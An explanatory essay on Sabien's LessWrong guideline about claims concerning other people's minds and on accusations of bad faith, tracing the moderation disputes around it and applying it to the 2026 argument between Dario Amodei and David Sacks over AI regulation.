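The moderators planned to moderate more strictly in general, but Arnold didn't expect them to give special priority to strawmanning or to "making unfounded statements about a person's inner state". Their time was limited, and Arnold thought these problems wouldn't necessarily come first even if they had far more of it. He thought users should strongly downvote a comment that misrepresents someone, leave one reply saying that it seems false, and mostly move on. He hadn't seen anyone else argue that these problems were nearly as urgent as Sabien thought.

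Sabien believed that LessWrong had already lost some of its best contributors because of this policy, and proposed asking about ten who had left whether a policy closer to Sabien's position would have made a difference. Sabien promised to take it seriously if, say, five out of eight disagreed. This was the kind of fair test Sabien recommends to accusers. Arnold liked the idea of a poll in principle, if the team could manage it.

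One user who often avoided commenting said they would take part perhaps ten times as much if they could rely on someone outside an argument to step in and judge it. They suggested a limited-use button for summoning a moderator. A moderator answered that LessWrong had once tried to recruit more people for this work but found few who were both suited to it and interested. The moderator also doubted that a single judge would settle much, guessing that Sabien would have appealed against the moderator's own ruling and Achmiz against a colleague's. A jury might work better, the moderator said, but would take about ten times the effort.

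The weakest part of Sabien's procedure is that nobody neutral decides whether an accused person has passed the accuser's test. The moderators knew both men well and had spent hundreds of hours working out how to moderate them. If they couldn't expect to agree, a stranger reading one thread has little chance of judging correctly whether the accused passed.

### Later reviews and the wording today

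In a comment for the 2023 Review, part of LessWrong users' annual review of older posts, a reviewer writing as a moderator proposed changing the tenth guideline in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. The reviewer thought the word "absolute" was "just overstating it" and suggested "a higher standard" instead, with how much higher depending on context. After rereading the detailed sections, the reviewer found them mostly fine and thought people were objecting to the short versions. The reviewer would have been happy to link moderated users to an adapted copy if a couple of such points were resolved and the post finished in the top fifty.

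Other reviewers returned to the blocking of users. One liked most of the guidelines and sided with Sabien against the blocked users, but wanted Sabien's name in the post's title because critics on an "unbalanced playing field" couldn't argue their case in the comments. Another conceded that the blocks had probably kept out some valid criticism but still thought the post deserved a high score. The moderator had planned to let blocked users write reviews but forgot to build the feature in time, so offered to add their reviews by hand. LessWrong published the review results in February 2025.

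In August 2025, Oliver Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* announced a three-year ban, LessWrong's best-known moderation decision of that year. The ban has little to do with Sabien's guideline, since neither side's case depends on whether Achmiz made careless claims about other people's minds. Habryka had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for roughly seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. An outside observer thought Sabien was one of the main examples behind the decision. Habryka replied that the core of the case didn't link to any exchanges between Sabien and Achmiz, and that even the 2023 judgment hadn't had much to do with how Achmiz behaved in that particular thread. A long rebuttal, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, argues that the ban contradicts LessWrong's stated values and praises Achmiz as the critic to have around when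 you may be fooling yourself.

The tenth guideline still has its original wording, including "absolute", although Sabien reworded the fourth during the first discussion after a reader objected to one word. As late as September 2025, the commentary on the tenth promised a future essay by either Arnold or Sabien. It now refers readers to Sabien's 2021 essay *Split and Commit* instead. That essay usefully explains how to keep a second hypothesis in mind, but it doesn't make the argument Arnold had found missing, that claims about other people's minds need a higher standard than other claims.

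## Accusations of bad faith, in general and in arguments about AI

Accusing someone of bad faith means claiming they are hiding their real aim or belief, so it is a claim about their mind. Sabien discusses such accusations mostly under the fifth guideline, which is to aim for convergence on truth and behave as if the other person is doing so too.

The guideline asks people only to "behave as if" others are pursuing truth. Sabien admits in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* that plenty of people, even on LessWrong, spend much of their time pursuing something else. But Sabien thinks misunderstandings and small lapses of temper are far more common than real bad faith. If you answer every apparent offence in kind, you will often attack someone who meant no harm, and that person will think you started it. Sabien therefore recommends giving people two extra chances. This does little harm, because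 dishonest people will usually reveal themselves soon.

Sabien illustrates this by rewriting "You're clearly here in bad faith." In the first rewrite, the speaker lists three false statements from the other person's last three comments, says the other person must know they are false, and repeats the accusation. In the second, the speaker admits that a lot of what they have read "really sets off my bad-faith detectors", gives an example, and suggests slowing down or starting over. The speaker adds that it would be easier to relax if the other person answered a comment they had ignored or gave some reasons for a disputed belief.

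The first rewrite has better evidence than the original but is no easier for the accused to answer. The second asks for something that an honest person could easily provide. Sabien also warns against setting traps, where you decide before you write something that a certain reply will show the other person is dishonest. You can recognise a trap by noticing that you want them to fail.

### What two extra chances are worth

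Sabien gives no figures, but an invented example shows why patience might help. Suppose 20,000 people comment on a post, and 5 percent of them are there in bad faith. Those people misquote the post in 40 percent of their comments, and everyone else misquotes it in 10 percent. A comment from someone in bad faith is therefore four times as likely to contain a misquotation as a comment from anyone else. The table tracks the people who misquote the post every time they comment.

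| Misquotations so far | In bad faith | Honest | Chance of bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 2 | 160 | 190 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 | 19 | 77% |

If you accuse people of dishonesty after one misquotation, you will be right about 17 percent of the time. Waiting for two more raises that to about 75 percent. Sabien also warns against treating someone who is probably innocent as slightly guilty. Most of the people you suspect after one misquotation have done nothing dishonest at all.

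The 77 percent in the last row is too high, though, because it is calculated as if each misquotation were independent evidence, and a single misunderstanding can cause all three. Suppose a tenth of the 1,900 honest people who misquoted the post once had misread a key word and will misquote it in every comment. After three rounds, all 190 remain, along with about 17 who were merely careless, and the chance of bad faith is 24 percent.

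You learn very little from the extra chances by just waiting for someone to misquote you again. If you show them the correct sentence and ask how they read it, most honest people will correct themselves, so you will have a much better reason to suspect anyone who carries on.

### Davis's objections

Zack M. Davis, the critic whom Sabien had blocked, thinks the fifth guideline misunderstands how arguments reach the truth. In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* (2023), he compares a discussion to a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. If the market puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 85 percent and a trader thinks it is 80, she can profit by betting against rain. Traders make the price more accurate by trying to profit from each other's mistakes, without trying to agree. Similarly, Davis thinks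 people should join a discussion when they believe it has got something wrong.

Davis therefore thinks it is nearly contradictory to argue with someone while behaving as if they are aiming to converge on the truth. You could believe that they are trying and failing, but he points out that "I'm not calling you dishonest, I'm just calling you stupid" isn't very respectful either.

This overlooks people who disagree because they know different things. Davis himself gives a good example in a later post, *Assume Bad Faith* (2023). You think a concert is on Thursday. Your friend, who has just checked the website, says it's on Friday, and you change your mind at once. Your friend had no reason to think you were dishonest or stupid.

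Davis's other, stronger objection is that Sabien writes about good faith and cooperation almost as if they were the same thing. Davis thinks they are independent, since someone can be hostile in good faith, like an honourable enemy, or cooperative in bad faith, like a fair-weather friend. He imagines asking someone whether they see him as a cooperative partner. They answer that they don't, that they think his arguments are bad, and that they want to refute him in public, partly to raise their own status at his expense. Davis considers this a good-faith reply because the person is candid about their motives. The distinction matters for the tenth guideline because hostility is easy to see and easy to mistake for dishonesty.

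Davis also asks why anyone should care about a speaker's motives when they can judge the arguments on their merits. A LessWrong reviewer partly agreed, but would want different defences in a place full of sincere people who make mistakes than in one full of people who pick whatever evidence suits them and pretend otherwise. That seems right, because you can't check evidence that a speaker left out, so how much you trust them should affect how hard you look for it.

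In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis goes further and argues that hidden motives are everywhere. Honest disagreements about facts tend to end quickly, as with the concert, so a disagreement that drags on usually has some other cause. He imagines a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland and an environmentalist who opposes it. The regulator can block the expansion only to protect birds, so the two argue about whether a gas from the factory makes birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer, and the public gets worse information about the gas.

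Davis thinks it is silly to treat bad faith as a rare and shocking offence, since nearly everyone has ulterior motives. He recommends answering the argument by default, and discussing motives only as a last resort when someone keeps evading the point. Even then, he suggests naming a specific motive, such as "you don't want to be pinned down", so that the other person can explain their real reason.

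One reviewer objected that honest people may keep disagreeing because they started from different assumptions. Another thought Davis had missed the purpose of assuming good faith, which is to stop people in a conflict from growing ever more distrustful. You can do that without believing anything false, by remembering that you may have misread the other person.

In practice, Davis and Sabien are closer than their posts suggest. Both think people should usually answer the argument, and neither sees value in a bare accusation of bad faith. But Davis worries more about people who can't mention someone else's obvious motive, and Sabien about people who have to defend themselves against being accused of a motive they don't have.

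### What counts as bad faith

They also need to agree on what the accusation means. Davis says someone is in bad faith when their apparent reasons aren't their real ones, whether or not they know it. If someone tells you a green apple is red, you end up with the same false belief whether they are lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses.

In ordinary use, however, bad faith usually means deliberately misrepresenting your beliefs or intentions. Merriam-Webster's legal definition begins with "intentional deception". Davis's own examples fit this narrower meaning. They include a soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire, and a lawyer who prosecutes a case she knows to be false.

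The definition of bad faith changes how much evidence an accuser needs. Under the narrow definition, a misquotation isn't enough, and the accuser has to show that the person knew what the post really said. Under the broad one, the accuser only has to show that the person would have made the same claim whatever the facts were. That is easier to establish, but it is a much milder charge. If almost everyone has hidden motives, the 5 percent in the example should be closer to 100, and calling someone's argument bad faith hardly distinguishes it from anyone else's. An accuser who proves only the broad charge can mislead an audience that assumes the narrow definition.

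Davis admits one practical difference. A merely biased person will often give way to a good enough counterargument, while a conscious liar will keep lying until caught. So an accuser who isn't sure which it is should try correcting the person first.

There is a serious argument for the broad definition. In *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), the LessWrong user Benquo replied to Nate Soares, whom Sabien later included among thirteen admired communicators. Soares had argued that almost everyone in small, trusting communities means well, and that casting doubt on this depletes a valuable shared resource. Benquo thought this left out people who follow incentives that reward distortion. For example, a company might test advertisements until it finds the one that attracts the most customers, without checking whether it is true. The advertisement could then be false even though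 nobody decided to lie.

Benquo had been criticising organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People often answered, in effect, that they had never held a secret meeting where they decided to lie. Benquo considered this irrelevant, because anyone could check whether what the organisations published misled people.

The tenth guideline allows this kind of criticism. "This charity's last nine estimates were all too high" describes conduct, and a critic can say it without knowing what anyone at the charity was thinking. But Benquo called the pattern "bad intent", which most readers will take as a claim about minds. One commenter noted that accusations of bad faith are attractive partly because people can make them on thin evidence, and asked whether Benquo had met the standard of evidence the post demanded. The reply, apparently from Benquo,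 was "Nope! Good point."

Others objected that Benquo had compared an organisation to a Ponzi scheme in an earlier post, which they said made it harder to trust Benquo as a fair evaluator. Benquo answered that earlier, gentler posts had received little attention, and saw no appeal in going back to "a style that wasn't working". This problem is awkward for Sabien too, because critics will learn to insult people if readers respond to insults and ignore careful criticism.

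### An early quarrel about AI

In 2019 a LessWrong writer argued that people in and around AI had strong incentives to claim that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, was coming soon. The writer called the result a scam. A commenter objected to using words like "lie" and "scam" for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. The writer replied that they didn't know how conscious the fraudster Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he still ran a pyramid scheme.

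Madoff is a poor comparison. Investigators could show that his clients' money was missing without knowing what he had been thinking, but nobody had comparable evidence about AI forecasts. It was also easy to argue that incentives pushed the other way. Another commenter said that most AI researchers thought general AI was far away, and that many feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed.

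The writer had at least quoted people, which gave them something more definite to correct than a description of AI researchers' general attitude would have. One quoted researcher wrote in to say that the post had taken a remark slightly out of context, and explained what they had meant. The writer apologised and added a note.

Six years later, a participant who had been sceptical of the hype admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, the AI boosters had been right that most people underrated it. In 2019, even an accurate account of the boosters' motives would have misled readers who took it as a reason to expect little from AI. Those readers would have done better to follow Davis's advice and answer the argument.

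### "Regulatory capture"

Arguments about motives have since moved from forums into national politics. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for regulating the most advanced AI. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to have the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture".

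None of these people had agreed to follow Sabien's list, so it would be silly to fault them for breaking it. But the list helps separate their claims about conduct and effects, which anyone can investigate, from their claims about minds.

Amodei's conduct is not in dispute, since the plan is public. Sacks's main argument is about effects. He wrote that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection, but its strength depends on who the rules would cover. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei is asking for rules on "all frontier AI companies", meaning those with the most advanced models. Much of the objection would no longer apply if a law covered only those companies, but it would be a serious problem if the threshold were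 low or fell over time. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify, so there may be pressure to include them.

It is less clear whether Sacks made any claim about motives. "Regulatory capture" usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which can happen without anyone planning it. But people also use the phrase to suggest that a company wants regulation in order to hurt its competitors, and the quoted words don't show which Sacks meant. It would be unfair to accuse him of calling Amodei a liar based on two words. Sabien's seventh guideline, on separating what someone said from what it seems to imply, applies to Sacks's words as much as the tenth applies to claims about Amodei.

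Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) was more direct. It quoted VandeHei and Allen and added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position". The word "perhaps" makes this a hypothesis, and a sensible one to consider, but Political Wire gives no evidence for it and doesn't say what would count against it.

VandeHei and Allen made a claim about minds too. They wrote that the people building AI "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control it without regulation, and suggested that maybe we should believe them. Sabien's social reasons for care hardly apply to this kinder interpretation, because nobody feels attacked when a journalist calls them sincere, but the reasons for keeping a second hypothesis in mind apply equally.

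Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence that fits one better than the other. Amodei's public warnings are weak evidence, because a sincere executive and a calculating one could both have written them. By his account, Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is slightly stronger evidence because it costs the company something, though six weeks isn't long. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. That reporting makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the concern for Congress, although some executives may still see a commercial advantage in it.

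In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He thought liability for harmful products should discipline them, without a system of government approval. A company's refusal to slow down alone wouldn't show whether it really feared its own technology, because you would expect a refusal either way. A company that feared its own technology might keep going if it also feared its rivals' technology, because stopping alone wouldn't stop the rivals. Amodei says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

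That same month, Sacks suggested that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." This is a claim about a large, unnamed group's state of mind. It is also in tension with the suspicious reading of "regulatory capture", since people who are panicking are sincerely afraid. Both could be true if calculating executives are exploiting a frightened public, but showing that would take separate evidence about each group. People can also be frightened of something dangerous, so the word "panic" doesn't help anyone find out how dangerous AI is.

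### Whether the standard suits the powerful

Sabien wrote the tenth guideline for people who want to work something out together. Amodei and Sacks are instead trying to persuade Congress and the public, and each can reach a large audience whatever the other says. Sabien considers it slightly underhanded to address one person while really trying to win over an audience, but in politics everyone knows the audience is there.

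The guideline could also do harm if people applied it strictly to powerful companies. The best evidence of a company's intentions is in its internal messages, which outsiders usually can't read. If critics had to meet the highest standard before questioning its motives, the company could protect itself by keeping its records private, an advantage that a LessWrong commenter accused of hiding something doesn't have.

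Critics often don't need to prove a motive. People expect a judge who owns shares in a company to step aside from cases about it, even without proof that the judge is corrupt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar argument.

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. His main question is whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and an executive with a large financial interest is a bad choice of regulator even if he is sincere.

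This approach has limits, because motives help predict what people will do when nobody is checking. If a law leaves a company to decide whether a model is safe, it matters a great deal whether the company's leaders would accept a large loss to keep a promise. Critics need to be able to discuss that, sometimes on incomplete evidence.

Sabien asks accusers to give their reasons, say what would change their minds, and apologise for the rudeness. The first two work as well in public life as on a forum. Someone who suspects Anthropic of trying to shut out competitors could say they would reconsider if the company backed a clear exemption for small firms. The apology matters much less, because the head of a company worth more than most countries produce in a year has other ways to defend himself.
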